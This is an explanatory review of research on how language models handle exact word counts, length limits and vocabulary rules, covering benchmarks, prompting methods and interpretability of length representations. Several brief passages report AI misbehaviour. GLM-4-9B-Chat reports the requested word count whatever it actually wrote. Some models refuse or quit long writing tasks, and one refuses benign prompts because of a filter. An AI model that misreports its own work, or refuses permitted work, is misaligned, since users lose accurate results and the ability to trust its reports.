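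The small open model Qwen2.5 7B behaves much like this writer. In *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave it open-ended questions with different length conditions, let it plan first and kept the closest of its attempts. It exceeded a 100-word maximum 7.5% of the time and fell short of a 500-word minimum 29.5% of the time. But it missed a range of 100 to 150 words 63% of the time, and one of 160 to 200 words 66% of the time. When asked for exactly 100, 200, 300 or 400 words, it was off by 23% to 31% on average. A range of 100 to 150 words allows only 20% on either side of its midpoint, which is less than the model's average error.

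### LIFEBench: from 16 to 8,192 words

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for an exact, maximum or minimum length. Its 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, included open questions, documents to summarise, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task was combined with all three kinds of request and ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese), to make 10,800 cases.

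Their basic measure is the length deviation:

deviation = (words written − words requested) ÷ words requested

Averaging deviations can mislead, because a text that is far too long cancels out one that is far too short. The researchers therefore convert each deviation into a length score from 0 to 100. For exact totals, the formula is:

score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation), if the text is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2 × deviation), otherwise

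With a target of 100 words, a 90-word text has a deviation of −0.1 and scores 100 × e^(−0.5), or 60.7. A 110-word text scores 100 × e^(−0.2), or 81.9. The researchers penalise short texts more because a user can cut surplus words but has to write missing ones. If the request is for "at most" or "at least" a given length, any text that meets it scores 100.

The table shows average scores for five of the models, all from early 2025 or before.

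| Model | Exactly N | At most N | At least N |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60 when asked for an exact length. A model whose texts were all 10% too short would score about 60. Nineteen models scored above 90 when given an upper limit instead.

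A high length score doesn't mean that a model often hits the exact number, because near misses also score well. With a target of 100 words, a 99-word text scores 95. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, ran GPT-4.1 on the exact-length part of the benchmark. It averaged 62.9, higher than all but one or two of the original models, but only 4.5% of its texts had exactly the right length.

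GPT-4o scored 97.0 for upper limits and 72.6 for lower limits, but the gap may partly reflect the scoring formula and the choice of limits. The formula penalizes a text that is 10% over an upper limit less than one that is 10% under a lower limit. Several of the limits are also much longer than a typical answer, which would stay under 4,096 or 8,192 words anyway.

A later version of the benchmark reverses the order. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, counted tokens instead of words and used targets from 32 to 1,024 tokens. GPT-4o scored 77.9 on upper limits and 98.5 on lower ones. A 32-token maximum requires a model to write far less than usual, whereas almost any answer meets a 32-token minimum. So the difficulty of a limit seems to depend on how it compares with the length the model would write without it.

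The token version also includes newer models. On exact totals, GPT-5.4 scored 37.4 when it answered directly, hardly better than GPT-4o's 35.5. These scores aren't comparable with those on the original benchmark, and a token target may be harder than a word target because token boundaries aren't visible to a model. Training aimed at length helps more. A method from Zhang, Du and colleagues, which combines a length reward with counting practice, raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on the original benchmark from 53.8 to 80.6 for targets under 4,000 words.

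Longer targets were harder to hit. In the original tests, o3-mini scored above 80 on exact totals up to 128 words and above 70 up to 2,048, but no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. Some of these failures had little to do with counting, because models sometimes stopped early or refused to write so much. At 8,192 words, this happened in more than 10% of responses on average. When asked to continue a passage, 21 of the 26 models kept to the requested length less well if the passage was longer.

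### Misjudging how much is on the page

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues think a central problem is that models misjudge how much they have written. They prompted each model to end its text with a word count, then compared that count with the real one. Models tended to overshoot short targets and undercount their words, and to undershoot long targets and overcount. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, gave the requested number even when its text was a different length.

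A model that just repeated the requested number would report too few words when it wrote too many and too many when it wrote too few, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The test shows that models don't report their errors, but it can't show whether their activations contain a better estimate of the length.

Xie and Lee tested counting separately from writing. They gave 11 models sentences of one to ten words and asked how many "tokens" each contained. The models were right at least 95% of the time for one or two words but less than 20% for ten. These results may understate how well the models count words, because "tokens" can also mean parts of words.

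Yuan, Tan and colleagues found that models made large errors when they had to state the length of a text straight away, but much smaller ones when they wrote a running total every few words. The researchers also estimated that poor counting contributed most to missed lengths, followed by trouble identifying separate words, then trouble fitting the content to the length. Poor planning contributed least. When models divided a target among the parts of an answer, the parts usually added up to about the right total.

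### Short answers and the wording of the request

If models missed length targets only because they lose count over a long text, they should do very well on answers of a few words. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* with a benchmark called WISE. They asked thirteen models 100 simple questions, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three answers for every wording of the length request. The main results exclude two Gemini models, whose recorded answers stayed very short whatever the target, possibly because of a technical fault.

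The table gives the average pass rate of the other eleven models, with 8 standing for whichever target applied.

| Wording of the request | Exact hits |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly 8 words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly 8 words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly 8 words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than 8 words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than 8 | 28.9% |

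Even with the plain wording, models hit the exact length only about half the time, though the average error across all answers was only 0.7 words. Vasileva found a much lower pass rate, 15% or less, for targets of 40 to 60 words, but most of those prompts also contained other constraints.

The wording affected some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 hit the target 82% of the time with the plain wording and 79% with the "avoid using any number" version. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, fell from 63% to 43%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 55% to 5%.

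Negative phrasing isn't the only cause, since the double negative at the top of the table did as well as the plain request. In a further test with nine models, Zhan and colleagues moved the number to the end of a positive sentence, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly" followed by 8, and exact hits fell from 55% to 37%. The worst wording in the table was still mostly clear to people. Five annotators judged that it required an exact count in 90% of cases, compared with 100% for the plain request.

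An inability to count would presumably affect all these wordings equally, so some of the failures must come from how strongly, or in what way, the instruction affects the model's output. Wording also affected keyword use. When six of the models had to use a given keyword exactly once, switching from positive to "avoid" wording lowered the pass rate from 77% to 44%.

The same six models answered the 100 questions again with a permitted range of 8 to 12 words.

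| Wording | Exact number of words | 8 to 12 words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 47.2% | 89.4% |
| "Avoid" | 22.6% | 80.6% |

The range nearly doubled the pass rate for the positive wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit the exact number 58% of the time but landed in the range every time, as we would expect if its lengths are generally close but often off by a word or two. The "avoid" wording also lowered the pass rate less with the range, probably because many of the extra errors it caused were small enough to stay within it.

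### Reasoning before answering

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning for targets of 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words. The model wrote a draft, counted its words and revised it if the length was wrong. This helped somewhat with short texts but failed with longer ones.

In the token version of the benchmark, reasoning clearly improved scores for exact totals:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
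|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.1 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.5 | 53.2 |

The earlier results were less consistent. The original LIFEBench includes six pairs of closely related models or settings, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. The reasoning version scored higher in four pairs, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points below DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4 points lower with reasoning. A model can use reasoning to count, but it may not do so.

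When reasoning helps, it suggests that the model can count the words in a draft well enough to bring it closer to the requested length. The model has more difficulty keeping count while deciding what to write.

### Countdown markers

Xie and Lee prompted models to count down within the answer by putting a number before each word, starting at the target word count. A five-word answer might read "5 Tides 4 rise 3 twice 2 every 1 day 0". A program then removes the numbers.

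The table shows how often GPT-4.1 hit the exact length with and without the countdown. The results are for English, except in the last row, which also includes Chinese.

| Test | Plain request | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Text on any subject, 1 to 1,000 words | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| Answers to varied questions and tasks | 9.7% | 74.9% |
| LIFEBench, 16 to 8,192 words or characters | 4.5% | 39.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure above 95% for the varied questions, but its detailed results support the lower one.

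The countdown replaces a hidden running count with a visible one, so the model only has to subtract one from the last number it wrote. The countdown's success on free text shows that GPT-4.1 can end a passage at the requested word count when the number of words left is written out.

Numbering every word in a countdown also makes the writing worse. On the varied questions, a model judge's average score for GPT-4.1 fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model first wrote an ordinary draft and then rewrote it with the countdown, its score rose to 5.33, and it still hit the exact length 67% of the time.

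The countdown method works poorly for some models. With free text, o4-mini's exact hits rose from 42% to 51%, but its average deviation rose from 4% to 48% because it sometimes refused the task or stopped after a few numbers. In the token version of LIFEBench, the countdown lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 30.9 to 28.8, possibly because the model has to pair each number with a token, which is often only part of a word.

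### A tool that counts words

A program can also do the counting. In MarkerGen, a system by Yuan, Tan and colleagues, a model first plans its answer and writes a draft with little emphasis on length. The model then rewrites the draft while a program counts the words and inserts notes such as "[100 words]" into the text. For a 200-word target, the notes come after 100, 150 and 175 words, and then at ever shorter intervals. If the result is still the wrong length, the model tries again.

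Across five small and medium-sized open models, this reduced the average error from about 18% to under 6%. The comparison method also let models plan and make several attempts, so planning and retrying alone don't explain the gain.

The researchers then had Qwen2.5 32B insert the notes itself, without the counting program. They tried several fixed intervals between notes:

| Words between notes | Error when the model counts | Error when the program counts |
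|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 16 | 34.6% | 4.9% |
| 32 | 32.5% | 5.5% |
| 64 | 20.4% | 5.2% |

Accurate notes made a large difference, which is good evidence that poor counting causes much of the error. But it can't be the only cause, because even with a correct count after every word, the model missed by almost 5%, or about ten words in a 200-word answer. Yuan, Tan and colleagues noticed that frequent counting disrupted the writing and made models stop too early.

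A model also has to end its text sensibly at the right point, which is a separate skill. That may be one reason GPT-4.1 did better with the countdown when it could write about anything than when it had to answer a particular question.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained another kind of tool, a small separate model that predicts from an unfinished text how many more tokens the main model will write. At each step, software checks several likely next tokens and picks the one whose predicted remaining length best fits the target. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's score for exact token counts from 30.9 to 64.8 in one pass.

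The main model's weights stayed the same, so its likely next tokens already included ones that led to a better length. It lacked a reliable way to choose among them. The average deviation was still 44%, and picking less likely tokens could make the writing worse, which the length score wouldn't measure.

### A second pass

A program can also count the words in the finished text and ask for another version if the length is wrong. Xie and Lee tried this with GPT-4.1 on the varied questions, for up to 15 rounds. When the model could see all its earlier attempts, exact hits rose from 9.7% to 67.4%, after about eight rounds on average. The judge's score also rose, from 4.84 to 5.78, so retrying preserved answer quality better than the countdown did.

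Much of the improvement could come from luck rather than from the model learning from its mistakes. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, 15 attempts would produce at least one exact hit 78% of the time (1 − 0.903¹⁵ ≈ 0.78). The real chance from luck alone is probably lower, since some questions are harder than others and the model would often fail repeatedly on the harder ones.

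Zhang, Yang and colleagues' results help separate luck from revision. They gave Qwen2.5 7B eight calls for each text in the token version of LIFEBench:

| Method | Length score | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30.9 | 71% |
| Eight separate attempts, keeping the closest | 58.1 | 29% |
| Token count reported between sections | 66.6 | 16% |
| Eight rounds of revision | 71.3 | 14% |
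| Eight rounds of revision with the length estimator | 83.6 | 6% |

Keeping the closest of eight attempts nearly doubled the score without making the model better at judging length. Revising an earlier version added another 13 points. Using the estimator within each revision helped further, which suggests that correcting a finished text doesn't fully make up for poor control of length while writing it.

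## What a model represents about the length of its own text

Language models process text as tokens rather than words, a common explanation for missed word counts that is partly right but leaves many of the failures unexplained. Zhang, Du and colleagues, who trained models with a length reward and counting practice, name tokenization as one reason models have trouble with a request for "100 words". Researchers who examine models' activations often find more information about length in them than the finished text would suggest.

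### How words split into tokens

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that tokenizers differ in where they cut the same text and how many tokens they use for it. Common words usually take one token and rare words several. A tokenizer might cut a five-word sentence like this:

Tid | ewater | marsh | es | flood | twice | daily | .

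The sentence has five words but eight tokens, including the full stop. The model receives the tokens as eight numbers. These numbers don't indicate which tokens start a word, so the model has to learn that in training. At this ratio, a model that counted every token as a word would end a text meant to be 100 words long after about 63 words.

Requests for a set number of paragraphs are a simple way to test the tokenizer explanation, because how words split into tokens doesn't affect the paragraph count. Vasileva's models always wrote the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but often missed it when there were several. Adding constraints doesn't change the tokenizer, so the drop in accuracy must have another cause.

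Models also miscount when there are no words to split. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. Each model was almost always correct up to some length, then suddenly almost always wrong. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

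The format of the input affected how many items a model could count. One model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). When Dai and Fan tried 11 formats on 16 models, differences between the models explained 77% of the variation in these limits, and differences between the formats explained only 6%. But among six open models with similar limits, differences between the models explained 39% and differences between the formats 30%.

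*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that every model counted lists of random strings more accurately than the comparison lists, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each random string took about four times as many tokens. This is the opposite of what we would expect if extra tokens caused the errors, although random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped. Some errors had no obvious connection with tokens. For example, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters tended to answer with even numbers, and in one test it answered "12" for 85% of the lists of 11 items.

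*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' success on rules about letters for 2,007 words. Models did worse on words with more letters, even after controlling for the number of tokens (partial correlation −0.45). The number of tokens made little difference after controlling for the number of letters (−0.11), and none in five Qwen models that share a tokenizer. Yet tokenization ought to matter most for these rules, since a token's ID doesn't show its spelling.

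Tokenization can still make a word count less accurate, because the model has to work out how many words its tokens form. But models can learn such conversions. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line, which is even less apparent from its input than the number of words.

### Expecting, counting and stopping

A model asked for exactly 100 words could have three kinds of information about length:

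- **A rough expectation.** Before the model writes anything, its activations may indicate that an answer to this question will run to about 150 words.
- **An accurate count.** Partway through, its activations may record that the text has 87 words so far.
- **A count that it uses to stop.** The model may compare 87 with 100 and end the text 13 words later.

A model can represent that its answer will be long without counting words, and it can keep an accurate count that doesn't affect when it stops. So we can infer little about whether a model can follow an exact word limit from evidence that it represents length, until we know which kind of representation the researchers found.

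### Predicting how much is left

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested whether language models represent the expected length of an answer before they start writing it. They used linear probes, which are linear models that predict a quantity from another model's activations. One probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the total number of tokens in the answer. The researchers trained separate probes for Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Mistral 7B, and compared each with a baseline that always predicted the dataset's median length.

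On the natural-language datasets, the probes' average error was between 0.57 and 0.88 of the baseline's. These are the results for Llama:

| Type of question | Error when guessing the median, in tokens | Probe's error, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 59 | 42 |
| Competition maths | 166 | 115 |
| Multiple choice, with reasoning | 204 | 117 |
| Problems with long reasoning | 212 | 142 |
| Trivia | 58 | 44 |

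This is only a rough expectation. Llama's answers to the school maths problems averaged about 227 tokens, so an error of 42 tokens is nearly a fifth of the length. A simple statistical model that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary improved on the baseline by about half as much as the probe did. A probe that reads only the prompt can't do much better, because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to each problem, an answer's length typically differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine.

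Another probe predicted the number of tokens remaining from the activations at each token of the answer. Its average error on Llama's maths answers was 37 tokens, compared with 44 for a countdown that took the prediction at the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token generated. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe's error was more than one token lower than the countdown's in 13 and more than one token higher in 5. The activations therefore often contain an updated but imprecise estimate of the remaining length.

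The estimate can also go up. In Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, and fell by about one at comparable points without a correction. This looks like a forecast that changes when more work is needed, but the probe may just have learned to associate the token "Wait" with long continuations.

Merzouk and colleagues also trained probes on tasks such as counting down from a stated number to zero, where the prompt determines the length. For Llama, the probe's error at the end of the prompt was 5 tokens, against 150 for the baseline. But probes trained on these artificial tasks beat the baseline on only 2 of 28 tests with other datasets, compared with 29 of 44 for probes trained on ordinary questions. A probe can predict the length of a countdown from the number in the prompt, and that signal may be unrelated to length in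 other tasks.

#### Moving along the probe's direction

A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations. Merzouk and colleagues added multiples of this direction to Llama's activations while it answered the maths problems, much as they would a steering vector. At layer 24, it changed the length as follows:

| Strength | Average length, in tokens | Answers cut off at 1,024 tokens |
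|---|---|---|
| −12 | 111 | 0% |
| −8 | 155 | 0% |
| −4 | 213 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 227 | 0.5% |
| +4 | 240 | 0.7% |
| +8 | 283 | 2.1% |
| +12 | 741 | 58% |

Like Stolfo and colleagues' conciseness vector, this direction makes answers longer or shorter without setting a particular length. Its effect was also less consistent at other layers. At layer 8, a strength of +4 shortened answers, while at layer 16 the same strength made two-thirds of them continue until the cut-off.

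The researchers didn't try random directions for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the direction the probe found. They also didn't check whether the steered answers were still correct. As they point out, the experiment shows that the direction can influence length, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary writing.

Models can't easily predict the length of their own responses when asked. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions predicted their response lengths almost no better than chance, and most fine-tuned models did only slightly better. Asking a model how long its answer will be is therefore a poor way to find out what its activations encode about length.

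### Counting what is already written

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for a count of the tokens written so far. They had models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families shorten sentences, saved the activations at each step, and trained a small neural network to predict the step number from them. They measured its accuracy with

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors ÷ variance of the true counts)

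where 1 means perfect prediction. Using the output of the attention mechanism in the second layer, R² reached 0.99 in several models.

An R² of 0.99 doesn't always mean the count is exact. The typical error is about 0.6 tokens if the true counts are spread evenly from 1 to 20, but about 3 tokens if they are spread evenly from 1 to 100. The summaries in this experiment were short, often a single sentence, so the count was probably close to exact. The attention mechanism also uses each token's position, so it is less surprising that the position can be read from the model. We don't yet know whether a similar method would recover an exact word count in a longer text.

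#### Scaling individual units

Moon and colleagues then looked for hidden units (individual numbers in the activations) that tracked the count. In Llama 2 13B, the best single unit had an R² of only 0.11 when the prompt didn't mention length. It rose to 0.38 when the prompt gave the length of the original sentence, the number of tokens to keep and the number to remove.

The researchers multiplied the most informative units by various factors while the model wrote. Positive factors generally shortened the summaries and negative ones lengthened them. In one example with the detailed prompt, multiplying ten units by −10 lengthened a 7-word summary to 19 words, while multiplying them by 10 shortened it to 6. Doing the same to the ten least informative units changed nothing. This comparison, which the probe-direction experiment lacks, makes it more likely that the effect depends on length-related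 units.

Without the detailed prompt, positive factors failed to shorten the text. The method also had little effect on models with grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design common in newer models, unless the researchers first fine-tuned them on the summarising task. The study shows that the model keeps a good count of length over short texts and that some units affect length, but it doesn't show that the model compares its count with the requested total.

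#### Where the information appears

Zhang, Du and colleagues probed Qwen2.5 7B for the length of its whole answer. They could read the length from layer 2 onwards at the answer's last token, but only from about layer 10 at the first token, when the length still had to be predicted. Merzouk and colleagues likewise found that their estimate of the remaining length improved mostly in the middle third of the network. Counting existing text seems to need little processing, while predicting length depends on working out what the answer will contain.

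A count in the early layers doesn't necessarily reach the output. Dai and Fan probed six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, while the models counted identical items. For strings short enough that a model could count them correctly, early-layer probes gave the exact number 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, and late-layer probes were less exact. For longer strings, the early-layer readings still rose with the true number of items, but the last-layer readings fell.

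When Dai and Fan changed the count that a probe could read at the final token, the models' answers hardly ever changed. Shifting the count at all the items' positions in the middle layers changed the answers in three of the six models. A probe can therefore find a count at a point where changing it has almost no effect on the answer.

Dai and Fan's models counted text they had received, not text they were writing, but the result is relevant to both. It may also help explain why counting practice alone barely improved length control in Zhang, Du and colleagues' experiments, because a better count doesn't help if the model never learns to use it.

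### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

To break lines at a fixed width, a model has to use a count of characters. Many emails, computer programs and scanned documents have a maximum line width, and models learn from them to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and gave it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The text didn't state the width, but by the third line the model assigned high probability to the line breaks.

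In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the line width is 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so it fits.

#### Building the count

The model's initial activations for each token reflect the token's length in characters. Attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, use these lengths to estimate the number of characters since the last line break.

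In the first layer, five heads produce most of this estimate. Each covers a different stretch of the line. Together they roughly multiply the number of tokens since the line break by the average token length, about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. For example, ten tokens would suggest 40 characters, and a few long ones might raise the estimate to 42. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more accurate.

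To see how the model stores the count, the researchers averaged its activations separately for each value from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. Position along the curve corresponds to position in the line of text.

A curve can keep neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish while the activations for all counts stay similar in size. On a straight line, the activations for 150 would have to be much larger than those for 1 to achieve the same separation.

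Two experiments confirmed that the model uses this information. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. They could also change whether the model started a new line by replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average for a different count.

#### Comparing the count with the width

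The model stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve in the activations at line-break tokens. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

A simplified version in two dimensions shows why this works. Represent the count i and the width k as points on a circle, at angles iθ and kθ. Suppose a head rotates the count forward by e characters and then takes the dot product of the two points, a standard measure of how well two directions agree:

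match = cos((k − i − e) × θ)

The match is greatest when the line is e characters short of its full width. With θ = 2 degrees, a width of 50 and e = 5, the match is 1 at character 45 but only 0.34 at character 10. If the model stored the two quantities as ordinary numbers, their product would keep growing along the line, with no peak near the end.

A single head isn't precise enough to determine how many characters are left. One head in Haiku, for example, gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model adds together the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum differs between such cases.

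#### Deciding whether the next word fits

The model also needs the length of the word it is about to write. Late in the network, its activations represent the characters left and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the token fits from those where it doesn't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. It distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors occurred because the model had predicted the wrong next word.

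The researchers also used the mechanism to find a way to mislead the model. The symbols "@@" can mark a new starting point for a line in listings of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted them into the aluminum example, some counting heads attended to the symbols as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a new line. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had a much smaller effect.

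These experiments show a model using a character count to act at a target length, and the interventions provide stronger evidence of this than a probe could. But the count is approximate. Early in the network, probes could read it with a typical error of about five characters, and the model distinguished positions less finely as the line grew longer.

An approximate count is often enough for line breaks, because the model only has to judge whether the next word fits, and the count restarts with each line. A line can also end in the middle of a sentence. To write exactly 100 words, a model would have to keep count for much longer and end the text sensibly at the hundredth word.

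### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) partly reproduces these results. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often models predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes to read the number of characters since the last break.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
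| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| GPT-2 family | 12–20% | 0.36 (one model) | 6 |

The stronger models' activations also followed a smooth curve as the count increased. The count was easiest to read somewhat later in the network than in Haiku, and never in the first two layers.

Model size doesn't explain the differences between families. Pythia 410M predicted line breaks far better than the largest GPT-2, which has more than three times as many parameters. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains. A count that a probe could read more accurately also wasn't enough to improve predictions. Qwen's probe did better than Pythia's, but the two models predicted line breaks about equally well.

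T-Tech didn't change the models' activations, so the study shows that open models have a readable count and can break lines, but not that they use the count to decide where to break them. It also doesn't show whether they compare the count with the line width, as Haiku does.

The curved representation doesn't extend to every ordered quantity. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for it in how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B represent bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found similar curves when a model could compute the quantity from nearby tokens. When it had to combine information from different positions or extract the quantity from meaning, the representations were more complicated or had no clear structure.

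### Counting down to a requested length

In line breaking, the model has to infer the width, but a user who wants 100 words states the number. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied stated targets in Llama 3.1 70B in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked the model for sentences with a given length and final word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". It almost always hit targets of up to ten words. Errors grew gradually for longer targets, but the median error was still under four words at a target of 24.

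To find out where the model stores the target, the researchers paired prompts that differed only in the number of words requested. Suppose one prompt asks for six words and the other for ten, and both answers begin with the same five words. The researchers stopped the ten-word answer after those five words and replaced the activations at "-word" in its prompt with those at "-word" in the six-word prompt. This made "telescope" a much stronger candidate for the next word, as if the user had asked for six words.

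The replacement worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and then largely stopped, which suggests that later tokens read the target at layer 18. Three attention heads there attend strongly to the "-word" token. One is most active early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards and the third near the end. Their combined output increases as the sentence approaches its target length, whatever that length is. They also match positions with targets on a pair of curves, as Haiku's heads do with counts and line widths.

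The same heads also work when the model has to infer the target. After two random strings of equal length, Llama predicted that a third would end at about the same point. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the predicted length fell to match. The heads' output was also high near the ends of tweets in news articles, lines of DNA code and cells in text tables.

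This is the most direct evidence that a model can use a stated length to determine when to stop. The replacement experiments show that the stored target affects the ending, but the evidence for the role of the three heads comes mainly from when they are active and how their activations align.

The experiment covered single sentences, and the model was told which word to finish on. A 100-word text usually has several sentences, and the model has to choose its own ending. If the countdown becomes less precise over longer distances, as the growing errors suggest, models would tend to get close to 100 words but miss the exact count. That would also help explain why Xie and Lee's written countdown made GPT-4.1 so much more accurate.

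## Banned words, required words and closed vocabularies

A model doesn't have to count anything to follow a rule about vocabulary, yet models break some of these rules about half the time. The rules fall into four kinds:

- **Include a word**, such as "estuary".
- **Avoid a word**, such as "however".
- **Avoid a letter**, such as "m".
- **Use only words from a list**, such as the 1,000 commonest in English.

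A model can meet a requirement to include a word with one sentence anywhere in the text, and nothing it writes afterwards can undo that. A banned word, a banned letter or a closed vocabulary restricts every word until the text ends, and a single slip breaks the rule. Some of these restrictions get in the way more often than others. A page about tides might contain "however" once or not at all, but the letter "m" appears in many ordinary words, and a list of 1,000 allowed words probably leaves out "tide" itself.

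Suppose that a model has the same small chance s of slipping at each of n places where the rule gets in the way. Its chance of getting through the text is then

P(no slip) = (1 − s)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error each time a rule excludes the word it would otherwise use, it will avoid a banned "however" that it would have used twice 98% of the time. If a closed list excludes the model's usual word at 100 places, it will make no errors only 37% of the time. To make no errors 90% of the time, its error rate would have to be about one in 950 such places.

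Vasileva's pass rates for single constraints fit this order. Models passed 98% of the time when given required words, 98% when given a forbidden word, and 47% when given a forbidden letter. Some of her deliberately impossible prompts banned a letter and also required a word that contained it, such as "telephone" with no "e". The models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter.

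A ban is also harder to follow if it describes a kind of word without listing the words. Purpura and colleagues told seven models to avoid unsubstantiated superlatives, and pass rates ranged from 66% to 79%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never used a word from a list of banned keywords, but they passed the superlatives test only 75% and 71% of the time.

### Hundreds of required words

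Models have difficulty including required words only when there are many of them. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. The words came from American companies' annual filings, and a program checked whether each one appeared in exactly the requested form. If a model refused, wrote an incoherent report or just listed the words, the software repeated the request.

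When asked to include 500 required words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Accuracy fell in three patterns as the number of required words grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then got worse. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily from the start. Weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku fell steeply at first and levelled off at 7% to 15%.

As the list of required words grew, models mostly left words out rather than using the wrong form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for each one it altered. Models also missed words late in the list more often than early ones, especially with 150 to 200 words, but this difference shrank when the list was so long that they missed words throughout.

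A long list of required words also needs a long report. Given 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Its reports became less coherent, while those of most other models stayed coherent.

These results are already out of date. For Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems repeated the test. It got similar results for three of the original models, but newer ones included all 500 words. The company then lengthened the list:

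- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words for lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but on longer lists it often used up its output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000. It also refused some prompts outright, apparently because a safety filter reacted to certain combinations of words.
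- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

The company ran GPT-5.5 only 92 times, so the exact limits are uncertain. But the best models can include far more required words than most users would ask for, while models of the same generation still often fail to write exactly ten words when asked.

### Replacing one word with another

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that IFScale measures more than how many instructions a model can follow. The benchmark rejects lists of the required words, which would be easy to write, so the model has to fit every word into one sensible report. Each added word makes that harder, however well the model keeps track of instructions.

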